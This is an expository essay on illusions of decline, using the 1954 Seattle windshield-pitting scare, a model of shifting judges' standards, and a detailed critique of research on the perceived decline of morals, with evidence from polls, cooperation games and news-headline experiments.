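# Illusions of decline and false alarms about falling quality

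## What it means to say that something has got worse

A perceived decline is a belief that the quality of something has fallen, whether or not it has. People hold such beliefs about public morals, household products, medicines and, in the last few years, AI systems. Sometimes the belief is correct because there has been an actual decline, which is a fall in the quality of the thing itself, whoever judges it. If the thing has not changed, the belief is an illusion of decline. People who make products or run services can find the two hard to distinguish, since complaints about real and imagined losses of quality tend to sound the same.

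A well-documented illusion spread through Washington State in the spring of 1954. On 23 March, Seattle newspapers reported damaged car windshields in a city eighty miles to the north, and over the next three weeks similar reports came from places nearer and nearer to Seattle. Seattle had its own reports by nightfall on 14 April. By the end of the next day, according to *Mass Delusions and Hysterias* (Bartholomew and Goode 2000), police had answered 242 calls about tiny marks on more than 3,000 vehicles, and the mayor had appealed to President Eisenhower for help. Many people blamed fallout from American hydrogen bomb tests in the Pacific. Police received 46 claims on 16 April, ten the next day and none after that. Harley Bovee, a chemist at the University of Washington, tested the rival explanations in his laboratory and concluded in June that the pits were ordinary wear from gravel and other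 small objects. Bartholomew and Goode write that drivers had begun looking "at, instead of through" their windshields.

The pits were real, but the drivers were wrong about their age. Some people were sure that they had seen the damage happen. Gardner (2020), in *What Pitted Seattle's Glass?*, describes a woman who circled each new pit with a yellow crayon and complained that she could hardly keep up, and two sheriff's deputies who radioed that five more had formed before their eyes. Bovee could not substantiate any such claim. The best evidence against them came from car lots. According to a historical essay by Alan J. Stein, quoted in Improbable Research's *History of mystery pits* (2008), Seattle police found pits on the used cars there but none on the new ones. Anything that fell from the sky would have marked both. The sudden end of the reports is weaker evidence, since a cloud of fallout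 could also have come and gone in three days.

Panic does not explain all of this. Bartholomew and Goode reserve the term "mass hysteria" for outbreaks of bodily symptoms and class the Seattle episode as a collective delusion, meaning the rapid spread of a false or exaggerated belief. The sociologist David Rohall, in GBH's *The Windshield Pitting Mystery of 1954* (2015), doubts that strong emotion drove people at all. A driver who read about mysterious pits, went outside and found some was reasoning from the available information. There were also a few real vandals, so a small share of the reports may have been correct.

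### Two quantities in one sentence

To say that something has got worse is to compare its state now with its state at some earlier time. The Seattle drivers had excellent evidence about the present, since they could see and touch the pits. They had almost no evidence about the past, because hardly anyone had inspected a windshield in February. The official inquiries did not provide it either. GBH repeats one account that officers examined 15,000 cars and found damage on more than 3,000. That means about one car in five was damaged when the officers looked, but without an earlier count it cannot show a rise.

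Police in Anacortes, a town north of Seattle, laid a sheet of glass on the roof of their station (Slater, 2023, *What really happened in the case of the Great Seattle Windshield Mystery*). It stayed clean for two days and had two pits on the third, and the police chief kept it as an exhibit. This was a better idea than counting pits on old cars because the police knew the glass had started clean, but they also needed to know how many pits a sheet of glass on that roof would collect in three ordinary days.

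Words like "bad" and "unacceptable" describe the judge as well as the thing, which complicates comparisons even when there is good evidence about both dates. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses a simple model of this to study votes on pairs of chatbot answers. In the model's simplest form, which covers one item at a time, a judge perceives quality *q* in an item and rejects it when *q* < *r*, where *r* is the lowest quality the judge will call acceptable. Rejections therefore become more common if *q* falls or *r* rises.

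Suppose a customer scores ten loaves from a bakery out of 100, and the scores are 42, 48, 53, 55, 58, 61, 64, 70, 77 and 85. With a standard of 50, the customer rejects two. The table shows four changes, each starting from the same ten loaves.

| What changes | Perceived quality, *q* | Standard, *r* | Loaves rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42, 48, 53, 55, 58, 61, 64, 70, 77, 85 | 50 | 2 of 10 |
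| The baker buys cheaper flour and every loaf loses 6 points | 36, 42, 47, 49, 52, 55, 58, 64, 71, 79 | 50 | 4 of 10 |
| The customer's standard rises by 6 points | 42, 48, 53, 55, 58, 61, 64, 70, 77, 85 | 56 | 4 of 10 |
| The customer starts turning loaves over and takes 10 points off three with burnt bases | 42, 48, 43, 55, 48, 61, 64, 60, 77, 85 | 50 | 4 of 10 |
| The customer comes late, when five loaves are left | 42, 48, 53, 61, 70 | 50 | 2 of 5 |

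In all four cases, the share of rejected loaves rises from 20% to 40%. Only the case with cheaper flour is an actual decline. A baker who knows only the rejection rate cannot tell which of the four has happened.

In the model, verdicts depend on the gap between *q* and *r*, so a change in one can hide a change in the other. If the bread's quality and the customer's standard both rise by 6 points, or both fall by 6, the customer still rejects two loaves even though the quality has changed. Verdicts can also become more lenient. Chen and colleagues cite research on an online labour market where average feedback scores rose sharply with no matching rise in the quality of the work.

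### Routes to a perceived decline

Since the middle of the last century, psychologists have studied why people's standards rise. In Harry Helson's adaptation-level theory, which Chen and colleagues draw on, people judge things against a reference point that combines their past experiences. As those experiences improve, the reference point rises and an unchanged thing seems worse. The experiences need not be of the same product, so someone who has been eating better bread in another town can come home and find the local loaf disappointing.

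Closer scrutiny lowers the quality that a judge perceives but leaves the judge's standard unchanged. The customer who turns the loaves over is no stricter about burnt bases than before, but can now see them. This is what happened in Seattle, and it also explains the case of the woman with the crayon, who would have found more pits the longer she looked, even if none were new.

A change in the sample can mislead a judge whose perception and standards stay the same. A customer who reaches the bakery late sees the loaves that other people left behind. Similarly, in 1954 newspapers and police switchboards gathered reports of scattered windshield pits in one place. Rohall points out that thousands of cases sounds like a lot, but Washington had millions of cars, and the cases came to less than 1% of that number. The sample of judges can also change. Chen and colleagues cite findings that early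 buyers of a product tend to like it more than later buyers do, so its average rating falls over the years even though nobody has changed their mind.

People can also get worse results because they start using a product differently. When a customer who used to toast the bread starts making sandwiches, the slices fall apart, even though the loaf is the same as ever. For AI systems, the equivalent is asking harder questions. Chen and colleagues count harder prompts among the reasons why answers may get worse with no change in the judge or in the model. Such a complaint is half right, because the person is getting worse results than before but the product has not declined.

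Memory can create an impression of decline that the table does not cover. Suppose the customer rejected two loaves in ten both last year and this year, but remembers last year's bread as uniformly good. Neither *q* nor *r* has changed, yet the customer will sincerely say that the bakery has got worse.

These routes often operate together. A drop in quality may make people look harder, and they then also find faults that were there all along. Their complaints will then overstate a real decline.

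### Ways of asking

How much memory and standards can distort an answer depends on the question. A researcher could ask customers to score the bread out of ten in March and again in September, then subtract one score from the other. Each score is a current rating, a judgment of how things are when the question is asked. Or the researcher could ask only in September, "Is the bread better or worse than it was in March?" The answer is a retrospective comparison, a judgment of how the present compares with a remembered past.

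Current ratings do not rely on memory, but each one reflects the standard customers held at the time. If customers grow more demanding over the summer, the September score falls even if the bread is the same. A retrospective comparison applies one standard to both dates, at least in principle, but it depends on accurate memory. In practice, a changed standard can distort this comparison too. Someone who has forgotten the taste of the March loaf but remembers being content with it, and who is not content now, will naturally conclude that the loaf has changed. When current ratings hold steady over the years but the same public keeps reporting a decline in retrospect, there is reason to suspect memory. The drivers in Seattle made the weakest kind of retrospective comparison, because they had not observed the past condition at the time.

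It also matters whether a person is judging one thing or comparing two. "This loaf is not good enough" is an absolute judgment, which measures one thing against a standard held in mind. "The left one is better" is a relative judgment, which compares two things seen together. Of the loaves that the customer scored 53 and 61, both are acceptable with a standard of 50, only the second with a standard of 56, and neither with a standard of 65. The customer prefers the second loaf every time, because the standard *r* plays no part in the choice. Chen and colleagues therefore expect relative judgments to be steadier than absolute ones while standards drift. They caution that if judges may also answer "neither", the standard determines which pairs produce a preference, so it can still affect the tally of wins.

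Relative judgments are of limited use for detecting decline. Judging one loaf better than another doesn't establish whether either is fit to eat, and it requires both loaves to be present, whereas last year's bread is gone. The car lots happened to offer a way around the second problem. Nobody could put a windshield from February beside the same windshield in April, but comparing a new car with a used one was a fair substitute, because the new car would have been exposed to any fallout but not to years of gravel.

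### Right and wrong in both directions

Someone deciding whether a decline is real can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. Suppose an inspector judges the bakery's bread by the number of complaints each week for 100 weeks. In ten of those weeks the bread is worse than usual. Six of the ten have ten or more complaints, three have five to nine, and one has fewer than five. In the other 90 weeks the bread is unchanged, but people still complain. Nine of these weeks have ten or more complaints, 21 have five to nine, and 60 have fewer than five. The inspector can report a decline at ten complaints or, less cautiously, at five.

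| Outcome | What happens | Weeks, reporting at ten complaints | Weeks, reporting at five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct report | The bread is worse and the inspector reports it | 6 | 9 |
| Missed decline | The bread is worse and the inspector says nothing | 4 | 1 |
| False alarm | The bread is unchanged and the inspector reports a decline | 9 | 30 |
| Correct silence | The bread is unchanged and the inspector says nothing | 81 | 60 |

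Lowering the threshold from ten complaints to five cuts the missed declines from four to one but raises the false alarms from nine to 30. No threshold avoids this trade-off, because some ordinary weeks bring more complaints than some bad ones. If the bread has got worse and customers say so, but the inspector dismisses their complaints, that is also a missed decline.

The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. The mayor's appeal to Eisenhower was a false alarm, but not a foolish one. Six weeks earlier an American bomb had exploded with far more force than its designers expected, and Gardner records that 23 fishermen on a Japanese boat eighty miles away suffered severe radiation poisoning. If there had been fallout over Seattle, waiting until June for Bovee's report would have been the worse mistake.

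The only way to reduce both false alarms and missed declines is to find evidence that differs more between a real decline and an apparent one. Another thousand telephone calls to the Seattle police would not have helped, because people would have found pits in their windshields and reported them whether the pits were two days old or ten years old. Testing the suspect particles with a Geiger counter and looking at the cars on a car lot provided better evidence.

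## The belief that morals are declining, and whether it is false

People have long complained that others are less kind and honest than they used to be, and American pollsters have asked the public about it since at least 1949. The psychologists Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert collected the answers in *The illusion of moral decline* (*Nature*, 2023). They concluded that people all over the world believe morals are declining and that they are almost certainly mistaken. The paper draws on 12,492,983 participants, but fewer than 5% of them gave a view on whether morals had changed, while the rest described morals at the time they were surveyed.

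| Source | What participants judged | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 177 poll questions in the United States, 1949–2019 | Whether morals had changed | 220,772 |
| 58 poll questions in 59 other nations, 1996–2007 | Whether morals had changed | 354,120 |
| 107 poll questions in the United States, 1965–2020 | Morals at the time | 4,483,136 |
| 33 samples from outside the United States | Morals at the time | 7,432,736 |
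| Six online studies by Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2020–2021 | Morals now and in earlier years | 2,219 |
| Total | | 12,492,983 |

### Who reports a decline, and whom they blame

The polls about change asked people to compare the present with the past. One asked whether society had become "less honest and ethical in its behavior" over the last few decades. On 84% of the American questions and 86% of those from other countries, a majority said that morals had declined. The share of people who said so depends on the wording of the question. On one question that Gallup repeats, about 70% say every year that morals are getting worse, as Mastroianni notes on his blog, Experimental History. The "at least 60 nations" in the paper are the United States and the 59 others, but the "at least 70 years" apply to the United States alone, because the foreign polls span only 13 years.

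People's answers reflected more than general pessimism. They reported more decline over longer periods than over shorter ones, and many saw improvement in how particular groups were treated, with 59% saying so of African Americans and 50% of gay people.

Many of the old polls left "moral values" undefined or did not specify which past they meant, and none measured how far people thought morals had fallen. Mastroianni and Gilbert therefore ran their own surveys in 2020. They asked Americans to rate from one to seven how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were in different years. A nationally representative sample of 698 adults gave average ratings of 4.91 for 2000, 4.76 for 2010 and 4.39 for 2020. In another sample, the average fell from 5.20 for the year the participant was born to 4.89 for the year they turned 20 and 4.28 for 2020. Older participants reported a larger total fall, but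 they were looking back over more years. When the researchers divided the fall by each person's age, young and old agreed on the annual rate.

A population can get worse because the same individuals behave worse over time, or because worse people replace better ones who have died. To separate these causes, Mastroianni and Gilbert asked 319 adults to rate the morality of several age groups in 2005 and 2020. To measure perceived change in individuals, they compared ratings of people aged 35 to 95 in 2020 with ratings of the same people fifteen years earlier. To measure perceived replacement, they compared ratings of young adults in 2020 with ratings of people over 80 in 2005. Both scores predicted how much overall decline participants saw. Each extra point of perceived decline in individuals was associated with half a point more overall decline, and each extra point between generations with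 about a sixth of a point more.

Nobody in that study said outright whom they blamed, so the link is statistical. A later sample of 283 gives more direct evidence, with average scores below zero for both individuals and newer generations. However, the result for individuals lost statistical significance when the researchers put back the participants they had excluded, most of whom had failed attention checks.

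### The argument that the belief is false

To show that the belief in moral decline is false, Mastroianni and Gilbert needed evidence about morals themselves. They looked for poll questions that asked about the present and that pollsters had repeated at least ten years apart. Typical examples were "Were you treated with respect all day yesterday?" and whether people mostly try to be helpful or mostly look out for themselves. Others asked whether the respondent had carried a stranger's belongings, or let a stranger go ahead in a line, in the past twelve months.

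The answers hardly changed over time. In the American polls, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3% of the variance in responses on average, and less than 1% in almost every case. In the samples from other countries, it explained less than 0.2% on average. In Nautilus' *Is Morality in Decline?* (2023), Mastroianni gave the example that about 90% of people say every year that others treated them with respect the day before. The Gallup survey mentioned above is more striking because its respondents rate the present about the same each year but also say each year that things are getting worse.

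Step by step, the reasoning is as follows.

1. In every period that pollsters have studied, most people report that morals have declined.
2. Current ratings of other people's morals have stayed flat.
3. If morals had declined, current ratings would have fallen.
4. Therefore morals have not declined, and the belief that they have is an illusion.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject one of its premises. The reports of decline show only that people believe morals are declining. The case against that belief depends on whether the ratings are flat and whether a real decline would have lowered them.

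### Whether the belief has held steady

Mastroianni and Gilbert claim that a majority has persistently reported moral decline, and that people have reported it at the same rate for as long as pollsters have asked. They base the second claim on a straight line fitted to the 177 American results. A blogger who works with survey data objected in *Bad to worse?* (Just the Social Facts, 2026) that this line mixes more than 70 different questions, some about neighbourliness and some about crime.

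Averaging answers to different questions can hide a trend. Suppose 60% of people report a decline on question A in 1970 and 70% do in 1990. On question B, which has milder wording, 50% report a decline in 1990 and 60% do in 2010. The average is 60% at all three dates, although the belief has grown by ten points on each question. The estimated slope is also imprecise, at 0.07 with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.24. If the unit is percentage points per year, as its size implies, the upper end is a rise of about 17 points over the seventy years.

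The blogger could not refit the model because the polling archives own the data, so they looked instead at two questions that pollsters had asked many times. Satisfaction with the country's direction "in terms of morals and ethics" fell clearly over the years. Answers to whether moral values are getting better or worse showed no clear trend, though they are consistent with a drop after 2004. Satisfaction rose between early and late 2001, presumably because of the solidarity that followed the 11 September attacks.

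The post was not peer reviewed, and it relies on only two questions. It also doesn't show that the public's belief is correct, since most people reported decline throughout. But it weakens the suggestion that the belief never responds to events.

### How much change counts as none

In Astral Codex Ten's *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?*, the blogger Scott Alexander raised four objections to Mastroianni and Gilbert's work, concerning timescale, accuracy, measurement and sensitivity. His measurement objection involves a question on whether respondents trust most other people. The share who did fell from about 45% to about 30% over roughly fifty years. This looked to Alexander like a steep decline, but Mastroianni and Gilbert's method classed it as negligible. He suspected the choice of statistic was to blame, but added that he was no statistician and might have misunderstood.

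A short calculation supports him. If each yes counts as 1 and each no as 0, and the share of yes answers falls in a straight line from 45% to 30% with equal numbers of interviews each year, the individual answers have a variance of about 0.234. The yearly averages have a variance of 0.15² ÷ 12, or about 0.0019. The year therefore explains 0.0019 ÷ 0.234, or 0.8%, of the variance, which is the figure Alexander found for the trust question. The percentage is small because answers vary so much within any single year that even a large shift between years adds little to the total variance. On the same assumptions, if opinion on a yes-or-no question is split about evenly, an explained share of 1% corresponds to a shift of 17 points, and 0.3% to a shift of nine or ten.

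"Flat" therefore leaves room for moderate changes, but not for changes as large as people describe. In Mastroianni and Gilbert's representative sample, the average rating for 2020 was 0.71 standard deviations below the rating for 2000 (the standard deviation measures how widely answers spread). If the current ratings had fallen steadily by that much, the year would have explained about 4% of the variation in them, more than ten times the average they found. Even trust fell by only about 0.3 standard deviations over half a century.

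The objection about timescale is that most of the ratings do not go back far enough. By Alexander's count, which he admits was quick and covered only the American data, one series of current ratings goes back to the 1960s and three more to the 1970s, but the great majority cover roughly 2000 to 2015. He argues that people who talk about the good old days seldom mean the year 2000, and that fifteen years may be too short for anyone to notice a slow decline.

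In Mastroianni and Gilbert's surveys, participants rated people's morals lower for 2010 than for 2000, and lower again for 2020, so they believed in a decline during the years that the polls cover best. The polls provide much less evidence about earlier decades, and cannot show whether somebody who complained in 1980 that people had become less honest since 1950 was right.

### What the questions measure

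Alexander's doubts about accuracy centre on the one series from the 1960s, a question about whether there is anywhere within a mile of home where the respondent would be afraid to walk alone at night. The share who said yes was 34% then and is 37% now, although the rate of violent crime is about two and a half times as high. He explains that many people moved to the suburbs when crime rose, and felt as safe there as they once had in the city. Courts also sent far more people to prison, which would hold crime down even if more people were inclined to commit it. He notes that there is less violent crime now than in 1990. He argues that people adjust their lives to a change, so their answers can stay the same even when conditions are different.

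The sensitivity objection is that the method could miss even a large change. Alexander lists several poll questions from 2002 and 2013 on whether Americans had got better at treating gay people, African Americans and Hispanic people with respect. He argues that treatment of gay people improved greatly over those years, and that a method that registers no change there could also miss a decline. But the questions ask respondents to compare the present with the past, which weakens the example. If half the public says in both years that things have improved, they most likely kept improving. If Mastroianni and Gilbert did count such questions among their current ratings, they misclassified them.

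A larger objection concerns the word "morality". Alexander found no question in the collection about sex, marriage, drugs, patriotism, hard work or religion. Some Americans born in 1940 learned that morality meant churchgoing and chastity. By that standard morals have declined, since church membership has fallen from 75% to 50% in their lifetime and premarital sex has become far more common.

Mastroianni and Gilbert had deliberately excluded contested topics. Mastroianni had also already answered the point on Experimental History, where he wrote that the results are the same for "kindness", "honesty" and "respect". He added that when pollsters ask for examples of moral decline, people mostly mention disrespect and lying leaders. Alexander found this answer after publishing his post and responded in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 283*. He accepted that Mastroianni and Gilbert's own surveys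 show people today believe kindness and honesty have declined, but not that the older polls measured the same belief, since most of them used only the word "moral".

The political results favour Mastroianni and Gilbert on this point. If respondents had mainly been thinking of declines in churchgoing and chastity, liberals should have seen little or no moral decline. Conservatives saw more decline, but liberals in the representative sample also rated people in 2020 about a third of a point lower than people in the past.

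### When the standard moves with the level

The most serious objection is that, as with the bakery's bread, current ratings will not show a fall in quality if the judges' standard falls with it. This would be true even if every poll were long, precise and well worded.

Suppose the residents of a town return eight lost wallets in ten and expect about that much honesty from each other. Thirty years later they return six in ten and have come to expect six. A pollster who asks at both dates whether people in the town are honest may well get the same answer. Asked whether people are less honest than they used to be, anyone who remembers the earlier period will correctly say yes. If standards fall along with behavior, a real decline can therefore produce steady ratings of current honesty and a majority who report decline, which is the pattern in the polls.

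A rising standard can also hide progress, as it did in the chatbot votes that Chen and colleagues studied, where verdicts stayed flat despite a large improvement. Flat ratings alone cannot show whether quality stayed the same or improved while the judges' standards rose with it.

Moral standards could fall at the same speed as behaviour, in many countries and on many questions, without a remarkable coincidence. If people form their expectations from recent experience, as Helson's adaptation-level theory holds, their standards will follow behaviour, perhaps after a short delay.

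Alexander proposes that people absorb the morality of the time when they were young and keep judging by it for the rest of their lives. As the old die and young people with different standards replace them, the average rating of morality would stay level even though each generation sees a decline. He points out that this would also explain why participants dated the decline from about the time of their own birth. Mastroianni and Gilbert attribute that finding to selective attention to bad news, combined with memory that makes the past seem less bad.

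Alexander gives "kind" as an example of a word that has changed its meaning. The biblical Abraham fed any stranger who came to his door, but he also kept slaves and sent one of them into the desert with the child he had with her. A Bronze Age Hebrew would probably have thought him kinder than people are today, while a modern reader would think him much less kind.

There is good evidence that standards shift on contested subjects. The paper *Global directions of change in moral norms* recounts that unmarried couples who lived together caused scandal in Sweden in the mid-1800s and are now the norm there. In Britain and the United States over the last half-century, acceptance of homosexuality grew quickly and acceptance of the death penalty fell. It is much less certain whether the standards for "helpful" and "respectful", the words that matter for the flat ratings, have shifted in a similar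 way.

Mastroianni and Gilbert recognized this problem. If residents of Los Angeles called the traffic "heavy" in both 1942 and 2022, they write, it would be a mistake to conclude that traffic had not increased. They reply that most of their questions concern specific acts, and that words such as "stranger" and "line" did not change their meaning between 2010 and 2020. The table shows why such questions matter. Three histories would all lead people to report a decline. Current ratings stay flat in two of them, and only evidence that doesn't depend on a standard can tell those two apart.

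| What happened | Retrospective comparisons | Current ratings | Counts of specific acts | Choices in laboratory games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morals did not change and people misremember the past | Decline | Flat | Flat | Flat |
| Morals fell and the standard fell with them | Decline | Flat | Fall | Fall |
| Morals fell and the standard did not | Decline | Fall | Fall | Fall |
| What researchers have found | Decline | Mostly flat | Mostly flat | Small rise |

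### Evidence that needs no rating

Questions about acts are better than questions about character, because people can report whether they gave blood in the past year without having to decide what counts as generous. The steady answers to such questions are the paper's best evidence against moral decline, and that evidence is strong for the period after 2000.

Questions about people's own good deeds still have weaknesses. Respondents may flatter themselves, although that would hide a decline only if they had come to flatter themselves more over time. Opportunities to do good deeds also change. A person who shops online stands in fewer lines and has fewer chances to let a stranger go ahead, without being any less considerate. The collection also includes other types of question. One that Mastroianni often cites, about being treated with respect, leaves each respondent to decide what respect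 requires.

Laboratory games, which researchers have run since the 1950s, come closer to a direct record of behaviour because they record players' choices and don't rely on memory or ratings. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players separately choose whether to cooperate or defect. In one version, both earn 40 points if both cooperate and 20 if both defect, but a player who defects against a cooperator gets 60. In a public goods game, each member of a group decides how much of an initial sum to put into a common account.

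*Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?* (Yuan, Spadaro and colleagues) pooled 511 American studies from 1956 to 2017, with 63,342 participants, and found that players had become slightly more cooperative. Mastroianni puts the rise at about ten percentage points. The slope in the study's supplementary materials implies a similar figure for cooperation rates near the middle of the scale, with a margin of error from about three to fourteen points. The year explains only 2% of the differences between the estimates, but Mastroianni and Gilbert still treat the rise as good evidence. This is a further reason not to dismiss a trend because time explains little of the variation.

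One of the additional models in the supplement places the rise in cooperation between 1968 and 1999, decades for which Alexander found hardly any polls, so the games fill part of that gap. The same model shows no detectable change from 1999 to 2013. Another model, which splits the period more finely, shows no significant change in any single stretch. The safest reading of the whole series is that cooperation did not fall.

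In *The changes in cooperation among strangers in China*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined 254 Chinese studies from 1999 to 2019 and found that cooperation had risen there too, by more and over a shorter time than in the first group of studies.

College students supplied 626 of the 660 American estimates, and their willingness to give up a few dollars in a laboratory may not predict how strangers behave in public. The kinds of people who go to college also changed a great deal between 1956 and 2017, which could have changed the results even if no individual's morals changed. The upward trend did remain when the researchers accounted for several features of the games, such as group size, communication and the sex of the players.

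The games also allow a fairer test of the public's belief than any poll on "morality", because researchers can ask people about the same cooperation rates that the studies measured. Mastroianni and Gilbert explained the prisoner's dilemma to participants and paid a bonus for correctly estimating how cooperation rates had changed. People guessed that cooperation had fallen by about ten percentage points, but it had risen by about that much.

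Liu, Spadaro and colleagues (2026), in *The belief in a decline in cooperation in the USA and China*, found a similar belief in 628 American and 449 Chinese adults. Each participant estimated what share of people would have cooperated in four years between 1960 and 2030, and earned a small bonus for coming close to archived cooperation rates. In both countries, the estimates tended to be lower for later years. According to Silicon Canals, 65% of the Americans and 62% of the Chinese also said that people in general had become less considerate, helpful or cooperative. The study doesn't measure how wrong each estimate was, because the researchers used the archived rates only to calculate bonuses. Participants were also estimating the behaviour of the whole population, while most people in the archive were students.

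For one narrow kind of behaviour, then, researchers have a record whose trend is the opposite of what the public believes. Falling standards cannot explain that trend, because the players' choices did not involve judging anyone.

Some other measures have declined. *Empathy Changes Among Chinese College Students in the Context of Marketization*, a meta-analysis, found that empathy scores fell between 2009 and 2019, while cooperation in games was rising in China. It also cites research in which American students' scores for empathic concern fell between 1979 and 2009. Empathy scores usually come from people's descriptions of themselves, so a shifting standard may affect them too. In the United States, trust in other people fell during roughly the same decades in which cooperation rose. People may have come to expect worse of strangers who were behaving no worse, in which case the fall in trust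 would be part of the illusion. Or everyday conduct may have deteriorated in ways that a laboratory game cannot capture.

### Which conclusion survives

Asked in the *Nautilus* interview whether morality is in decline, Mastroianni answered "No, it's not" and said that he and Gilbert had found no evidence of decline anywhere. He is more careful on his blog, where his answer to whether the public is right is "Probably not". The paper describes its measures as "not definitive", though it says they strongly suggest an illusion. The evidence supports the more cautious versions. Kindness and honesty probably have not fallen since about 2000 by anything like the amount people report. The evidence for earlier decades comes from the games and a handful of polls, one of which shows a substantial fall in trust. Whether morals have declined in Alexander's broader sense depends on whose standard one applies.

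Most people, whether young or old, liberal or conservative, say that morals are declining. They also report a decline in cooperation, where the record shows a rise, so they would evidently say that things were getting worse even when they were not. A majority's belief in decline in a given year is therefore poor evidence that morals have declined. It does not show that they have not, because a majority would also report a decline if honesty had really fallen.

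The size of the majority may be more informative than its existence. If 70% say every year that morals are getting worse, another year at 70% adds almost no information. A sustained move away from the usual level on the same question, such as the long fall in satisfaction that Just the Social Facts reports, at least shows that something has changed, although that could be the public's mood or expectations rather than its behavior. To tell these apart, researchers would need a record of how strangers treat each other outside the laboratory, kept in the same way for decades. Liu and colleagues identify the lack of such a record as the main gap in the evidence.

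## How selective exposure and memory make the past look better

If people treat each other about as well as they did in 2000, the belief that morals are falling must come from the information that reaches people or from what they do with it. Mastroianni and Gilbert propose a two-part mechanism they call biased exposure and memory, or BEAM. People hear more about strangers who behave badly than about strangers who behave well, because bad behaviour attracts attention and news outlets report plenty of it. Bad memories also fade faster than good ones. People are more likely to forget a bad event, remember it as good, or stop minding it. The present therefore looks worse than the past, even if nothing has changed.

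In the Harvard Gazette (2023), Mastroianni gives the example of being turned down for the school prom, which was probably terrible at the time but may be funny now. A great prom, on the other hand, is probably still a good memory.

### How an unchanged world comes to look worse

Suppose someone hears ten reports a year about how strangers behave, six bad and four good. Each new good report adds one point to their view of people, and each bad one subtracts a point, so this year's balance is −2. If after twenty years a bad report counts half as much and a good one 90% as much, the balance for a year that long ago is 4 × 0.9 − 6 × 0.5, or +0.6. The person sees a fall of 2.6 points even though strangers behaved the same way in both years.

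| Reports each year | Share of force left after twenty years | Balance for this year | Balance for the past year | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 bad, 4 good | Bad 50%, good 90% | −2.0 | +0.6 | −2.6 |
| 5 bad, 5 good | Bad 50%, good 90% | 0.0 | +2.0 | −2.0 |
| 1 bad, 9 good | Bad 50%, good 90% | +8.0 | +7.6 | +0.4 |
| 6 bad, 4 good | Bad 90%, good 90% | −2.0 | −1.8 | −0.2 |

A person who hears mostly bad news will see hardly any decline if good and bad reports fade equally slowly, because both years will look bad. The illusion comes mainly from bad reports fading faster than good ones, and it arises even when the two are equally common. With *B* bad reports and *G* good ones, the past looks better than the present whenever the lost sting, *B* × 0.5, is greater than the lost pleasure, *G* × 0.1. This happens when there is more than one bad report for every five good ones. Someone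 who hears almost only good reports will see a slight improvement instead.

The fading rates here are made up, and Mastroianni and Gilbert give their own mathematical model in their supplement. The calculation here also assumes, as the mechanism requires, that people treat what is left of a feeling as evidence about how others behaved.

### People one knows, and the years before one was born

Mastroianni and Gilbert derive two predictions. The illusion should shrink, vanish or reverse when people judge those they know, because most of what people learn about their friends and relatives is good. The same should happen when people judge the years before they were born, because they have no memories of those years that could fade.

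To test the prediction about acquaintances, they also asked about the "personal worlds" of the 283 Americans who, on average, saw decline in both individuals and newer generations. These worlds were the family, friends, co-workers and neighbours they dealt with every day. Participants thought the individuals they knew had improved by 0.23 points between 2005 and 2020, while individuals in general had got worse by 0.15. In their own circles, they rated younger people 0.23 points below the older people they had replaced, about half the 0.44-point gap they saw among people in general.

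The results fit the prediction, but other explanations fit them too. People choose their company, so a friend who cheated someone in 2008 had probably left that person's circle by 2020, leaving those who had behaved well. Affection may also raise the ratings. Mastroianni and Gilbert write that their mechanism is at best one of many reasons for the difference.

People can come to think worse of others even if their memories don't fade. *Perceived changes in trait attributions to others and the self* (Sanbonmatsu, Adams and White, 2022), a study of 133 traits, found that people reported thinking worse of others over time and better of themselves. The researchers attribute this to how people ordinarily draw conclusions from behaviour. Most people start out with a good opinion of others, so they learn more from a rare lapse than from another ordinary day. For example, one theft can end a reputation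 for honesty built over years of paying for things.

Mastroianni and Gilbert tested the prediction about birth by asking 387 people to rate other people's morals at five dates. The average rating was 5.05 for forty years before the participant's birth, 5.14 for twenty years before and 5.13 for the year of birth. It was 4.96 for the year the participant turned 20, and 4.27 for 2021, when the study took place. Participants seemed to think that morals had stayed about the same until around the time of their own birth.

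Clearer Thinking, an organisation that reruns studies from randomly selected psychology papers, repeated this one with 533 Americans aged 18 to 69 and reported almost the same pattern (*Replication of a study from "The illusion of moral decline"*, 2024).

| Period | Change in rating, original study | Change in rating, replication |
|---|---|---|
| Forty to twenty years before birth | +0.09 | +0.09 |
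| Twenty years before birth to birth | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Birth to age 20 | −0.18 | −0.31 |
| Age 20 to the present | −0.68 | −0.73 |

In both studies, only the two changes after birth were statistically significant. Clearer Thinking registered its analysis before collecting any data, which the original researchers had not done, and Mastroianni wrote down beforehand which results would surprise him. He said he would be only mildly surprised if the small fall between birth and age 20 did not appear, but the fall was larger than in the original study.

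The finding is therefore solid, at least for Americans, but the explanation is unproven. Clearer Thinking stresses that the study provides no causal evidence for either half of the mechanism, and Mastroianni and Gilbert say much the same. The same pattern would follow from any account in which perceived decline begins with the observer's own life, including Scott Alexander's suggestion that people keep the moral standards of their youth. The mechanism also doesn't explain why participants rated the distant past well above the present, since someone with no information about 1940 could as easily guess that people were worse then. Perhaps participants extended a rosy picture of their childhood backwards.

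### Whether people prefer bad news

Some of the best evidence for selective exposure comes from headlines. Between 2013 and 2015 Upworthy, an early click-bait site, randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same story and counted the clicks. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed 12,448 of these experiments, with 53,699 headlines seen more than 205 million times. In a headline of average length, about fifteen words, each negative word such as "wrong" or "awful" raised the click rate by 2.3%, while each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. Because the headlines in each experiment led to the same story, the difference came from the wording rather than the events.

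These effects are small. On average, 1.39% of views led to a click, and a 2.3% increase would raise that to 1.42%, or about three extra clicks per 10,000 views. The effects are still notable because Upworthy presented itself as a source of positive news, which is presumably what its readers came for. An editor who always keeps the version with the most clicks would also apply the same small bias toward negative wording to every story.

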